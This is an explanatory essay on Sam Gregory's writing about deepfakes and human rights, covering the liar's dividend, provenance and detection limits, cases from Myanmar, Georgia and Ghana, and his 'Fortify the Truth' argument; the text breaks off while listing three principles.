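# Sam Gregory's Writing on Deepfakes and Human Rights

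## Who Sam Gregory is and what he has written

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and researcher who writes about deepfakes and their effect on video evidence. He spent most of his career at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses and press for justice. He joined in 2000, ran its programmes while social media, phone cameras and live-streaming changed who could film and who would see the footage, and served as Executive Director for his last three and a half years. WITNESS gave 28 August 2026 as his departure date. While there, he also co-chaired a taskforce on threats and harms at the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. He is now a visiting scholar at American University and sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian,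 according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Sam Gregory*.

### Deepfakes and the words around them

When Gregory started, *deepfake* did not have a settled meaning. In 2018 it usually referred to software that swaps one person's face for another's, and WITNESS (2018) acknowledged in the blog post introducing its work on the subject that the terms lacked good definitions. The word comes from the handle of a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces onto porn actors' bodies, according to Mozilla's 2019 Internet Health Report. It now covers any video, audio or image that someone makes or alters with AI so that a person or event appears real. In a well-known example from 2018, Barack Obama seems to warn viewers about faked speech, but the filmmaker Jordan Peele supplied the voice and mouth movements over existing footage.

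Synthetic media is a broader category than deepfakes and includes harmless and openly labelled work. For example, a film can be dubbed with AI so that the actors' lips match the new language, without deceiving anyone.

A shallowfake is real footage that someone makes misleading without AI, by simple means such as a false caption, a cut or a change of speed. In a March 2019 talk reported in MIT Technology Review, Gregory gave the example of a genuine video of a person burning alive. People have used false captions to pass it off as an event in Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma, and Gregory said that it incited violence each time.

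The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake, which is possible because everyone knows that fakes exist. For example, a police commander whom a bystander films ordering a beating could call the clip AI-generated. Castellanos and Santos (2026), who both work at WITNESS, point out in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that the UN's scientific panel on AI counts the liar's dividend among three harms to the information ecosystem. WITNESS has at times included the idea in its definition of deepfakes. Its *Backgrounder* (2022) defines them partly by the ability they give people to claim that any recording is fake. It helps to keep the two separate, because a person can dismiss a real recording as fake even when nobody has made a deepfake, as long as the public has heard of forgeries.

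Provenance and detection are two ways to answer the commander. Provenance is a record of how media was made and edited, and the strongest kind begins at the moment of filming. Gregory described this method, called "controlled capture", in a December 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub, *A scientist’s opinion*. An app adds the time and place to the recording and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the result cryptographically and checks for tricks such as re-filming an old video. Truepic is a commercial app of this type, and ProofMode, which WITNESS developed with the software group Guardian Project, is an open-source one.

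Detection starts with a file that may have no record of its origin. Software or a forensic expert looks for signs that someone generated or manipulated it. One technique that WITNESS described in 2018 magnifies tiny changes in a video to reveal a person's pulse, which a deepfake of the time would lack. In the same post, WITNESS was fairly hopeful, saying that detection was then easier than forgery and should keep improving. That hope has not held up well, and in November 2026 Castellanos and Santos wrote that reliable detection was out of reach for the people who need it most and that most content still carried no provenance.

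### The main texts

- **July 2018.** WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018) summarises an expert meeting held the month before and sets out an agenda for research and action.
- **2018.** "Heard about deepfakes? Don't panic. Prepare", an article for the World Economic Forum, took the slogan to a general readership.
- **2019.** *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, with Gabi Ivens, examines the dilemmas of authenticity infrastructure, meaning the tools, standards and platform features that create, carry and display provenance.
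- **2021.** Two op-eds in Wired deal with true video that people dismiss as fake.
- **March 2022.** An article in the academic journal *Journalism* considers how deepfakes, the talk about them and the proposed remedies affect frontline witnesses, the people who film or record abuses where they happen.
- **2023.** "Fortify the Truth" restates the case for the period of generative AI.
- **2024.** Gregory (2024), in *From Social Media to Deepfakes*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Westminster, comments on a selection of his own publications from 2012 to 2022.
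- **2025.** An opinion piece responds to Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

Gregory is not the sole author of everything associated with him. In the thesis, he lists the 2018 report among his own works, but WITNESS published it, and it condenses what thirty people said under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it, so a sentence in the report may be any participant's view. According to the thesis, half of *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* is his. The widely shared MIT Technology Review item on shallowfakes is a reporter's account of his talk. His World Economic Forum biography lists Wired and The Hill as publications he has written for, and MIT Technology Review as one that has interviewed him.

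In the thesis, Gregory also acknowledges his "privileged proximity and access" to the activists he writes about, and says that the resulting subjectivity informs his research. Much of his evidence comes from workshops and projects that he or his colleagues ran. This gives him material that a university researcher would struggle to get, but the organisation recommending a policy often gathered the testimony for it.

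### "Prepare, Don't Panic"

The position took shape around the meeting of 11 June 2018. WITNESS and First Draft, a Harvard project on misinformation, brought together technologists, researchers, human rights investigators and journalists. WITNESS's report groups the dangers they discussed under five heads:

- edits that add things to real footage or remove them;
- convincing doubles of real people;
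- remixed news clips that exploit the speed of the news cycle;
- floods of falsehood too large for fact-checkers;
- the reflexive excuse "That's a deepfake".

According to a boxed observation in the report, people should worry more about being unable to show that something real is real than about someone's ability to fake it.

Gregory bases his slogan for the response on the argument that most misleading videos are shallowfakes, so the existing emergency has little to do with AI. He also argues that talk of the end of truth helps those who want to deny abuses, and that people who already face such attacks know which remedies would help them and which would hurt. He therefore recommends working with those people on several partial remedies before deepfakes spread, and toning down the rhetoric.

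The claim about shallowfakes was based on casework. In the 2019 talk, Gregory said "tens of thousands" of such videos were in circulation, apparently as a rough estimate. He said malicious synthetic media were not yet in wide use and the tools had not reached phones. WITNESS had years of experience with recycled clips, and the investigators at the 2018 meeting described the same problem. With a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, they could often debunk a false photo or video in 30 seconds, but the same item might still circulate years later. Video had no good equivalent, so they had to search with still thumbnails. The report therefore recommended that platforms and search companies build reverse video search, which would help against shallowfakes and also expose any deepfake built on footage already online. The limits of the technology at the time also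 supported Gregory's view that malicious synthetic media were not yet widespread. Deepfake systems needed many good images of the target and a lot of computing power, and they frequently failed.

Nobody had measured the proportions, but others independently reached a similar view. *Deepfakes primer and forecast*, from the strategic communications research centre NATO StratCom COE, concluded in 2020 that the risks were real but somewhat narrower than usually portrayed.

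Gregory told the European Science-Media Hub that most deepfakes so far were sexual images made without consent, and that attackers were using them against public figures, activists, journalists and ordinary people. These targets were already being harmed, so "don't panic" must have sounded odd to them. WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* page does list naming and addressing gender-based violence and cyberbullying second among its twelve recommendations, after calming the rhetoric.

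The claim has held up reasonably well in the places Gregory cared about most. CIVICUS (2025), an alliance of civil society groups, still listed cheapfakes (shallowfakes) among the most common threats across the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The supporting claim that malicious AI fakes were rare no longer holds. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), the forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. That is one expert's estimate, and it covers all sorts of content, so it doesn't show whether a misleading video of a massacre is now more likely to be a deepfake or an old clip with a new caption.

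Gregory's case against alarm is that calling a video fake is much easier than proving it real. A general can dismiss a video with no effort, while the person who filmed it needs time and forensic skill to prove it is real, and the news moves on in the meantime. The excuse works only if the audience finds it believable, and presumably people find it more believable the more often they hear that they can trust nothing they see. In the 2019 talk, Gregory called that idea "in most cases simply untrue" and "a boon to authoritarians and totalitarians worldwide".

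The evidence at that stage was thin. The 2018 report treats deniability as a scenario. By December 2019 Gregory saw "a clear trend" of people using the excuse, but he named no case in the interview. His most concrete material came from workshops in Brazil with groups based in favelas, the country's poor urban settlements. They expected that deepfakes, or merely the belief in them, would help others challenge any video the groups shot of police or military violence. These groups had reason to know how the authorities treat inconvenient footage, but their expectation was still a forecast, and it concerned deepfakes and their reputation more than alarmist headlines. Gregory offered no measurement of whether the headlines do separate damage.

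Campaigning about deepfakes is also awkward because it adds to the talk about them. Gregory addressed this in WITNESS's *Preparing for deepfakes against journalism* (2019), a case study for a European report on news. He urged newsrooms not to move too fast towards a "you-can't-believe-anything" approach, because such distrust was "not yet justified". His argument was based on the facts of 2019, and it gets weaker as convincing fakes become common.

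The demand that affected people shape the response began as a criticism of WITNESS's own meeting. The 2018 report lists the groups that were underrepresented there, starting with people from the Global South and marginalised communities in the United States and Europe. WITNESS (2019) wrote in a July concept note that it wanted to correct this to avoid repeating mistakes from earlier responses to disinformation. Gregory pointed to platforms' use of AI to remove graphic and terrorist content, which also took down hundreds of thousands of videos containing evidence of war crimes in Syria. This example is the strongest support for the argument because a well-meant remedy had already destroyed material that human rights investigators needed.

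WITNESS's *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop* (2020) describes a November 2019 meeting with participants from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe, as well as the United Kingdom and Italy. The participants first learned how deepfakes work and how far automated detection had come. They next identified the threats that seemed most plausible and harmful in their own countries, and then judged the available technical, legal and educational remedies. This order guards against a danger Gregory raised in the December interview, that solutions would be developed before the problems were understood.

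Consulting such people raises different questions. Gregory asked who would have access to detection tools, what would happen on WhatsApp (which many of these communities use more than Facebook), and whether governments elsewhere would abuse laws modelled on American ones. In the Internet Health Report, he warned that if provenance tools became obligatory, others could use them against people who lack access or choose to stay anonymous. Consulting these communities also changes how one judges error rates. The 2018 report considers a false positive rate of .001 on a large platform. At that rate, a platform that received a million genuine videos a day would wrongly flag a thousand of them, and the particular concern in the report was that the errors would fall on a vulnerable group.

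Workshops like these can show what people fear and why, but not how often it happens, and WITNESS chose the participants. Still, the demand is partly about fairness, that people who bear the risk should have a say, and that doesn't depend on how often the harm occurs.

Deferring to the people closest to the harm may mean accepting more alarm than the advice to stay calm allows. When the 2018 participants discussed how afraid to be, some of the technical researchers were relaxed because they expected detection to keep up and thought the technology was overhyped. Those who worked more directly with platforms and vulnerable communities were more worried because they had seen faked content set off communal riots. Gregory could reply that shallowfakes had mostly caused those riots, which supports his first claim, and that worried people should prepare anyway.

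The participants also looked five years ahead. Some hoped that by then the public would know what to ask of a suspicious video and platforms would have robust detection, but others doubted that people would be ready. Gregory's TED talk *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?* (Gregory, 2023) appeared in November 2023, a little over five years later. According to its official summary, he warns of a fast-approaching world in which widespread, hyper-realistic deepfakes "lead us to dismiss reality".

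## When real video is dismissed as fake

Gregory had already warned about that kind of dismissal in two op-eds for Wired in 2021, both prompted by videos from Myanmar. Between them they make an argument in four steps:

1. People know that convincing fakes are possible.
2. A government, army or politician can therefore deny a real recording, and some of the audience will believe the denial.
3. The person who filmed it, and any journalist who uses it, must then prove that it is real.
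4. These people usually have the least access to the software, training and experts that could prove it.

The liar's dividend, a term Gregory takes from the law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney, refers only to the denial that real footage is genuine. Gregory also considers who has to answer that denial. A large newspaper can hire a forensic analyst when a senator calls its video fake, but a villager who films soldiers probably can't, so the same excuse should do more damage in the villager's case. Human rights activists had often seen opponents dismiss controversial footage as faked even before deepfakes existed.

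### Two videos from Myanmar

*Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'* (Gregory, 2021) begins with a video of a young woman leading an exercise class on a roundabout in Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital. She keeps dancing as a military convoy drives up to a checkpoint behind her, on its way to make arrests at the parliament during a coup. The video was real, but amateur investigators online argued for days, often using the jargon of image forensics, over whether she had used a green screen.

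Nobody in power started that argument, so the case shows public suspicion more than official denial. Gregory's evidence of official denial is the record of Myanmar's army and authorities, who he says had repeatedly shared fake images and challenged real evidence of abuses. He doesn't name a specific video of abuse that the army called a deepfake. He also reports that journalists and human rights defenders, some of them from Myanmar, feared having to prove repeatedly that true things were true.

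The second video appeared in March 2021, when military-run television showed Phyo Min Thein, the detained chief minister of Yangon, saying that he had given Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's deposed leader, silk, dollars and gold bars. According to Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, viewers noticed that his lips and voice were out of sync, and many called the video a deepfake. Some ran it through online detectors. Tech Monitor reported that Deepware's software gave a 98% certainty that it was a deepfake, while Sensity's indicated that it wasn't. Forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted couldn't be sure.

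Gregory thought a forced confession was more likely than a deepfake. He told KrASIA that the minister might be reading from a teleprompter, and he told Coconuts that compression explained the small visual flaws. He said someone was probably putting words in the minister's mouth, "but it is unlikely they are being placed there digitally".

This time the military had released the video, and its opponents called it fake. They had good reason to distrust it, but they were probably wrong that it was a deepfake. Gregory worried that people would start dismissing trustworthy footage too. If everyone assumes that a strange-looking video is a deepfake, officers can claim that a citizen's video of their abuses is one too. In the second op-ed, *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*, he used the case to argue for better preparation against both deepfakes and false claims that a video is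 one.

Later writers were more confident that the confession video was authentic than the experts were at the time. *TRIED*, a WITNESS report on detection tools (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), lists it as authentic media that detectors wrongly flagged, and cites Gregory's op-ed as the source. Gregory's wording also became firmer. In a July 2021 blog post for WITNESS, he wrote that it "probably wasn't a deepfake". In a later essay for MediaCommons, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, he called it a forced confession rather than a digital forgery, and wrote that online detection tools had wrongly identified it as a deepfake.

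### Why compression misleads detectors

Compression shrinks a video file by discarding detail viewers are unlikely to miss. Typical software divides each frame into blocks, stores fine texture only roughly, and records most frames only as changes from neighbouring frames. Platforms and messaging apps often compress a video again when someone uploads or forwards it.

Compression causes detection errors in both directions. Detectors look for faint traces left by a generator or face-swapping program, and compression can erase them, so a fake passes as real. Compression also leaves traces of its own, such as blocky edges and smearing around a moving mouth. These can resemble a badly blended face, so a real video may get a high score for manipulation.

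How often this happens depends on a detector's training examples. If its developers trained it mainly on clean, high-resolution files, its scores on a much-forwarded clip mean little. Deepware's 98% was a score of this kind, which can be read as a probability only for videos that resemble the training examples. Fact-checkers frequently told anlen and Wojciak's team that confidence scores were hard to interpret. The report also describes a detector that correctly labelled an AI-generated image as fake, then labelled it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.

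### Suspicion as the default

In a 2022 article in *Journalism*, Gregory extends the argument from Myanmar to frontline witnesses in general. He says in his thesis that the article is based on research and expert meetings, and he drew on citizen journalists, civic journalists and human rights workers as experts. The article also covers the analysts and investigators who verify witnesses' footage remotely.

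The thesis finds that doubt about video changes what activists have to produce, a point it also attributes to *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. Doubt encourages more elaborate evidence, such as combining several sources or mapping where events took place, and adds to the demand for provenance tools. More elaborate evidence may well persuade a court, but a bystander with one shaky clip can't supply it. The thesis also raises a concern about who will judge the evidence, since law enforcement dominates media forensics and reliance on technical proof may give technologists more say than lawyers or ordinary activists.

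Gregory's short MediaCommons essay is about the effect on audiences. It discusses the Myanmar confession alongside videos from Georgia in 2021, in which former president Mikheil Saakashvili announced on the eve of elections that he was back in the country. People examined his face and the backdrop for signs of fakery, and senior members of the ruling party claimed the videos were deepfakes. Georgia fits Gregory's central claim better than either Myanmar case because people in power made the denial.

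Gregory uses "forensic mindset" to mean, roughly, the habit of treating a video as a puzzle to solve by inspecting its pixels. He calls this approach "unwinnable" for the general public, since people can no longer tell real video from fake by eye. People also tend to find the flaws they hope to find. Many in Myanmar wanted the confession to be fake, just as some Trump voters wanted his January 2021 concession address to be fake.

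This complicates Gregory's own remedies. In the first Wired op-ed, he admits that teaching verification skills can encourage "disbelief by default", because constructive doubt can easily become conspiratorial reasoning. For ordinary viewers he recommends a simpler routine called SIFT, which doesn't involve examining pixels: stop, investigate the source, find trusted coverage and trace the original context. He wants forensic skills to go to journalists, human rights defenders and others whom a community already trusts, but this works only if the community accepts their verdict.

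Gregory writes in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* that by 2025 some human rights organisations had themselves asked WITNESS to confirm that evidence of atrocities was real before anyone had challenged it. This is a sensible precaution for each group, but it subjects some undisputed evidence to forensic examination. Gregory had already listed "excessive scrutiny" among the drawbacks of forensic analysis in *Fortify the Truth* (2023).

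### Who can get a video checked

Amateur investigators ran the confession through a detector they had found and got a score above 90%, but they didn't know how such tools work or when they fail, and they had no expert to ask. In his July 2021 post for WITNESS, Gregory concluded from this case that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful".

Giving more people access to detection tools also makes it easier for forgers to test their work against those tools and learn to evade them. The Partnership on AI, a research and policy body, calls this the deepfake detection dilemma. Early in 2021, the Partnership and WITNESS discussed the problem with focus groups of 12 to 15 journalists, fact-checkers, activists and disinformation specialists, who had attended earlier meetings on Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary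 organisation. They also wanted some open tools, because intermediaries might exclude the most vulnerable people, and they warned against assuming that a country's dominant media companies were trusted or independent of the government.

Access is also unequal in a way that cheaper software wouldn't fix. anlen and Wojciak report that common training sets show largely white faces, often talking straight to the camera, and that much of the speech is in English or Spanish. In a case from Ghana, darker skin and heavy compression together hindered the analysis of a politician's video. Experts analyzing a Sudanese recording had trouble because the tool couldn't process the local language. Another kind of detector compares a suspect clip with verified recordings of the same person. That can work well for a president with years of speeches online, but it failed for a local journalist in Venezuela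 who had too little public material, as a frontline witness usually would.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

In a 2021 post, Gregory called for a standing group of experts who could examine disputed media. WITNESS launched such a group, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, in March 2023. More than forty experts and members support it without charge.

A case begins when a journalist, fact-checker or human rights worker submits a file that may be fake, or that someone has called fake. WITNESS focuses on material that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights. Forensic teams run their own detection models and then examine the results, although some have declined files of very poor quality. One video was presented as evidence in a Georgian case against protesters. A tool flagged it because of blurred sections and a red circle, which the experts recognised as ordinary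 editing.

When the tools disagree, the teams turn to other methods. They received conflicting results on a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, so they traced related accounts and looked for images in a similar style. They concluded that the photograph was authentic. WITNESS then explains the findings and their limits in plain language to the fact-checker who asked.

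Real material is often the hardest to deal with. A Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The experts confirmed that it was authentic but struggled to produce evidence to prove it. One clear trace of a generator can expose a fake, but to show that a recording is real, the experts have to rule out the plausible ways of faking it one by one, and a sceptic can always suggest another.

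Sometimes the teams analyzing a recording can't tell whether it is real. A walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war appeared to contain military leaders calling for attacks on civilians. Radio speech differs from the detectors' training audio, and the teams reached no firm conclusion. Anyone heard on the recording can now claim it is AI-generated and no one can prove them wrong, so the liar's dividend doesn't require a fake or even a wrong verdict.

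Two figures from this work are often useful in arguments about deepfakes, but both need care. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a 2025 summary of the detection report, states that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed. Those cases came from roughly the Force's first two years and were 64% audio recordings, 31% videos and 5% images. Poor quality and heavy compression head the list of problems the experts raised. Gregory's 2025 piece on Sora reports that someone had dismissed real content as AI-made in one third of the cases WITNESS had "engaged with recently".

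Neither source gives a total number of cases, and Gregory doesn't define the period. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described the pilot as covering dozens of clips, so a handful of cases could shift either percentage. More importantly, people sent these files in because they were disputed, and the WITNESS form for prospective members describes the Force's cases as "some of the most difficult". The one-third figure therefore doesn't measure how often people deny real video in general, and the 36% doesn't measure how often detectors fail on an average clip. The figures do show that false claims of AI make up a substantial part of what reaches the Force, and that experts with good tools often can't settle the hard cases.

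*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026) reports a larger test that avoids the problem of referrals. The researchers started with 16,038 generated videos, kept the 633 that five separate reviewers had all labelled real, and paired each with a matching real video. They then ran three families of detectors. None detected the fakes reliably, and some results were close to random. A detector that can't tell a convincing fake from a matching real video also can't show that the real one is authentic.

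### Does the excuse work?

If detection is this weak, it may be the wrong thing to argue about. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognise. But he looks for institutional rather than digital backstops, meaning ways to settle a question when accounts conflict. A digital backstop might be a detector, while an institutional one might be a court that requires someone to vouch for a recording, or a newsroom that stakes its reputation on it.

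Wilde's view has historical support, since people manipulated recordings long before AI and societies still used them as evidence. Discussing the paper with Lawfare, he also considered how deepfakes affected the 2024 elections. Gregory doesn't claim the effect was large. According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), he told a panel in July 2025 that political deepfakes were increasing but hadn't reached a level that destabilised elections.

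Wilde's objection is strongest against the idea that wider access to detectors would solve the problem. Gregory had partly given up that idea by 2025, when he called detection "essential but insufficient". The Force depends on human judgement and reputation as much as on software. But an institutional backstop works only if people trust the institution. In Myanmar, the military both ran the television station that broadcast the confession and brought the charges that relied on it. A witness there can't expect the local courts to vouch for a video of soldiers. Outside experts can help, but their verdict also depends on trust, and a government can dismiss them as foreign agents.

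The most direct test of the liar's dividend is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, American Political Science Review, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal from a text report or a video, and the researchers then randomly assigned them a possible response from the politician. In some responses, the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, either to create uncertainty about the facts or to rally supporters against opponents. In others, the politician apologized or stayed silent.

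When used against text reports, the false claims raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. EGAP, a network that published a brief on the experiments, notes that support also rose among voters from other parties. Schiff and colleagues found the claims largely ineffective against video, and found no fall in general trust in the media. A further experiment suggested that fact-checking can cancel the politician's gain.

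The video result is awkward for Gregory because most frontline witnesses produce video. It also fits his 2021 advice to remember that what we see may be true. The experiments suggest that many Americans still believed what they saw, and if so, careless alarm about deepfakes could still damage their trust in video.

Gregory's texts contain several replies to the rest. The preprint dates from 2023, before Sora 2 and similar generators made realistic fake video easy to produce. Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that doubt about authentic footage has since risen sharply, and that false claims of AI are growing faster than AI manipulation itself, though they give no count. The participants were also Americans judging American politicians, which is quite different from judging an anonymous clip of soldiers in a country at war. And the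 experiments measured support for the accused, whereas much of the harm Gregory describes falls on the accuser, such as a journalist who loses a week proving that a video is real, even if every viewer ends up believing it.

Schiff and colleagues compared text with video but not audio, although almost two thirds of the cases in WITNESS's overview were sound recordings, such as leaked phone calls. A denial might work about as well against a phone call as against a written report, because listeners can't see anyone speaking.

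## What "Fortify the Truth" argues

Gregory's thesis in "Fortify the Truth" (*Journal of Human Rights Practice*, November 2023) is that people who film abuses need recordings that are hard to deny. Exposing fakes won't be enough to protect them if someone can successfully deny a true recording. He calls for "resilient witnessing practices" that would make videos trustworthy and strengthen vulnerable communities' accounts of their own lives. According to the abstract, generative AI adds to existing problems: governments suppress evidence, witnesses struggle to prove what they saw, and public trust is weak.

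WITNESS was using the idea before the article appeared. *Tackling Deepfakes in Journalism* (Gangji, 2022) quotes Gregory telling a webinar that part of the solution is "how we reinforce an ecosystem of trustworthiness". In March 2023, WITNESS brought journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists from several African countries to Nairobi for a two-day workshop. *Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Generative AI and Synthetic Media* (Jackson and Castellanos, 2023) describes the workshop. Three months later, WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023) used "Fortify the Truth" as the name of one of its seven recommendations.

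Gregory writes that he "identifies and speculates on" actions. His discussion of filming, verification and archiving deserves more trust than his speculation, because he could draw on WITNESS's experience of training people in all three. He could only forecast how text-to-video generators would affect advocacy, since few people could make a convincing video from a written prompt in 2023. Gregory learned forecasting methods as a fellow at the Institute for the Future in 2013. In his thesis, he admits that the methods in his earliest papers were "more opaque than necessary" and says he wants to speculate more rigorously in future.

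### What it took from "Cameras Everywhere Revisited"

Much of the groundwork is in "Cameras Everywhere Revisited", which Gregory published in the same journal in August 2019. It returned to a subject he had written about in 2010 and asked what had changed for people who document abuses with digital tools. As he summarises it in the thesis, the main worries were still safety, trust and the volume of video, but they had grown, and opponents of human rights defenders had become better at exploiting them. He also thought the prevailing pessimism about activism on social media went further than the evidence justified.

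Trust is the main subject of the 2023 article. Volume comes up in both the danger of floods of falsehood and the difficulty of watching and checking so much footage. Safety is less prominent in the abstract, at most implied by the "challenges" of authenticity infrastructure and the call for community control. This matters because concerns about trust and safety conflict. A witness can often make a video more believable by revealing who filmed it and where, but doing so may put the witness in danger.

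WITNESS's *Cameras Everywhere* project, which drew on the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa, had already put information overload, authentication and preservation under a single heading.

### Filming and storytelling

Gregory follows video through the stages of filming, storytelling, watching, analysing, sharing, advocacy and preservation. In an invented example, Teresa, who sells fruit outside a bus station, uses her phone to film a police officer shooting a man who is running away. The police claim that the man fired first.

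Generative AI also lets the police claim that the whole scene is synthetic. Gregory therefore wants filming guidance to cover deepfakes, as well as the opportunities and problems of authenticity infrastructure. WITNESS now offers what it calls "future-proof" guidance, which its *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI* describes as simple, practical steps that make footage harder to doubt. Teresa might pan from the officer to the station sign, so that others can establish where she stood, and keep the original file. A provenance app could record the time and place, but that record might also help the police find her.

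Teresa also has to decide whether to broadcast live. In the thesis, Gregory describes friction between the immediate value of footage to activists and its later value as evidence. If Teresa streams the shooting, the police can't suppress the footage by taking her phone, but she can't blur bystanders' faces first.

At the storytelling stage, Teresa's neighbours combine her clip with testimony to explain what happened. Gregory mentions "new presentation opportunities" here, and WITNESS says generative AI can, for example, disguise a witness, visualise a survivor's testimony or reconstruct a place. The neighbours could give a frightened second witness a synthetic face. They could also generate the seconds before Teresa pressed record, but an audience might mistake that reconstruction for footage. WITNESS's *Broader Areas of Intervention to Strengthen the Information Ecosystem* (2023) calls for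 ethical standards on AI-generated media in human rights campaigns, and clearly labelling such a scene would be an obvious minimum.

Using AI to enhance real footage can backfire, even when it is well meant. In early 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a resident, Alex Pretti. Someone then used AI to create a clearer, more dramatic image from real footage, and it spread. According to WITNESS, that image was used to discredit the authentic evidence. If one of Teresa's supporters sharpens her blurry clip with AI, the police can truthfully call that version altered and hope that people will doubt the original too.

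### Watching, analysing and sharing

Most people who see Teresa's video will be far away. Gregory uses "distant witnessing" to describe how such viewers can take an active part by remixing, collecting or verifying footage, or by accompanying activists through a live stream. He introduced the concept in a 2015 article and later tried it out in Brazil through Mobil-Eyes Us, a live-streaming project with activists based in favelas. Remote viewers could offer company and solidarity, but the activists had to weigh that against the risk of exposing themselves to surveillance.

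Generative AI makes distant witnessing harder because a viewer who wasn't there has only the screen to go on. Gregory also points to "normalized image manipulation": ordinary users filter and retouch their pictures so routinely that signs of editing are no longer good evidence that someone meant to deceive. WITNESS advises the media against "spot with your eyes" tips, which leave all the responsibility with the audience. A distant viewer of Teresa's clip would do better to follow the SIFT routine and look into who filmed it.

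Gregory's phrase "media forensic turn" refers to the growing use of technical examination to decide what images of abuse prove. It echoes the "forensic turn", a term from scholarship on exhuming the victims of mass violence. In the thesis, Gregory associates the trend with Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, and Forensic Architecture, which makes spatial reconstructions of events.

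Open-source investigation is the collaborative side of this turn. One volunteer could match the station roof in Teresa's clip to a satellite image, and another could estimate the hour from the shadows. A third might find a passenger's video in which the same shot is audible. None of them needs special authority, and anyone can repeat the work, which makes the result more persuasive than a detector's score that the public has to take on trust.

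Excessive scrutiny uses many of the same techniques, but to raise doubts rather than settle them. Someone decides that the officer's shadow bends strangely, and someone else asks why Teresa's hand is so steady. Each answer leads to another question, and nobody is discussing the shooting. The difference is partly whether the investigators would accept any evidence as enough.

Generative AI also weakens one of the investigators' best methods, which is comparing videos of an event from different angles. Such videos used to corroborate each other well because a consistent set was hard to fake. But Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI*, an article on work by WITNESS and a research project called TRUE, warns that AI tools can now depict the same event from different angles. The passenger's video therefore helps Teresa most if investigators can show that it came from a source independent of her.

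WITNESS has tried to bring the relevant skills together. Its *How do we work together to detect AI-manipulated media?* describes a meeting that connected forensic researchers with people who investigate and debunk online media. More recently, WITNESS has advised people to check sources and cross-reference content before using AI detectors, and in April 2025 it announced a guide to visual verification for communities. These efforts are useful preparation, but they don't give Teresa's neighbours the free evenings they would need to check content.

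Sharing the clip also carries risks. Gregory notes in the thesis that footage can harm the people in it even when too few others see it to help their cause. Teresa might post her video, get only forty views and still be identified by the police. Copies may also lose their caption and be reshared as footage of a shooting in another country. In 2023, WITNESS urged platforms and messaging apps to support tools that help people recognise this kind of shallowfake, including easy reverse image and video search.

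### Advocacy and floods of falsehood

At the advocacy stage, the neighbours show the video to people who can act on it, such as a prosecutor or a city council. Gregory has long favoured "smart narrowcasting", designing a video for a specific audience instead of hoping everyone will see it. In 2023 he wrote that both narrative advocacy and formal legal and policy processes must adapt to text-to-image and text-to-video tools.

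Gregory calls the threat "floods of falsehood". No item in a flood has to be convincing, as a single deepfake would. Suppose fifty generated clips of the shooting appear within a day of it. In some the man holds a gun, in others the officer is a woman, and in a few nobody is shot. A fact-checker could refute any one of them, but not all fifty before the council meets. Many residents may conclude that nobody knows what happened. Just Security uses the technologist Aviv Ovadya's term "reality apathy" for a similar outcome, in which people give up trying to distinguish true from false.

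Gregory had already warned of "firehose of falsehood" attacks on human rights narratives in the 2019 article, and here he applies that worry to generative AI. The forecast has partly come true. Wojciak and anlen report a sharp rise in suspected AI videos during 2025, especially after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2. This is evidence that synthetic video has become more common in general, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses it to flood a particular human rights case.

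When there are many false videos, verifying Teresa's clip may work better than debunking the others, because the neighbours have only one true video to defend, however many false ones appear. This is probably the best practical argument for Gregory's approach, although the council must still trust whoever verified the clip.

### Preservation and community control

Gregory calls preservation "critical". Someone may challenge Teresa's video when a trial begins years later, and by then a platform may have removed it or her phone may have broken. Generative AI makes an original file with a known history more valuable, because altered copies are easy to make.

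He also wants people to shape new "socio-technical infrastructure" for community control. In an archive, the community would decide who holds the footage, how to describe it, who may see it and when to withdraw it. If a foreign organisation owns Teresa's only surviving copy, it might publish the footage without knowing that a witness's daughter is recognisable. A neighbourhood association would know, but it would need money and secure storage, and a police lawyer could call it a biased custodian. Community control doesn't answer that charge, so the association might deposit a duplicate with an outside body while keeping the right to decide on its use.

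### Three principles

Gregory gives three principles for all of this work. The first is to act before a technology is in common use, because designers can change a plan more easily than a finished system, and companies are more willing to listen before they have invested. The drawback is that early recommendations depend on forecasts, so some effort will go into threats that never become serious.

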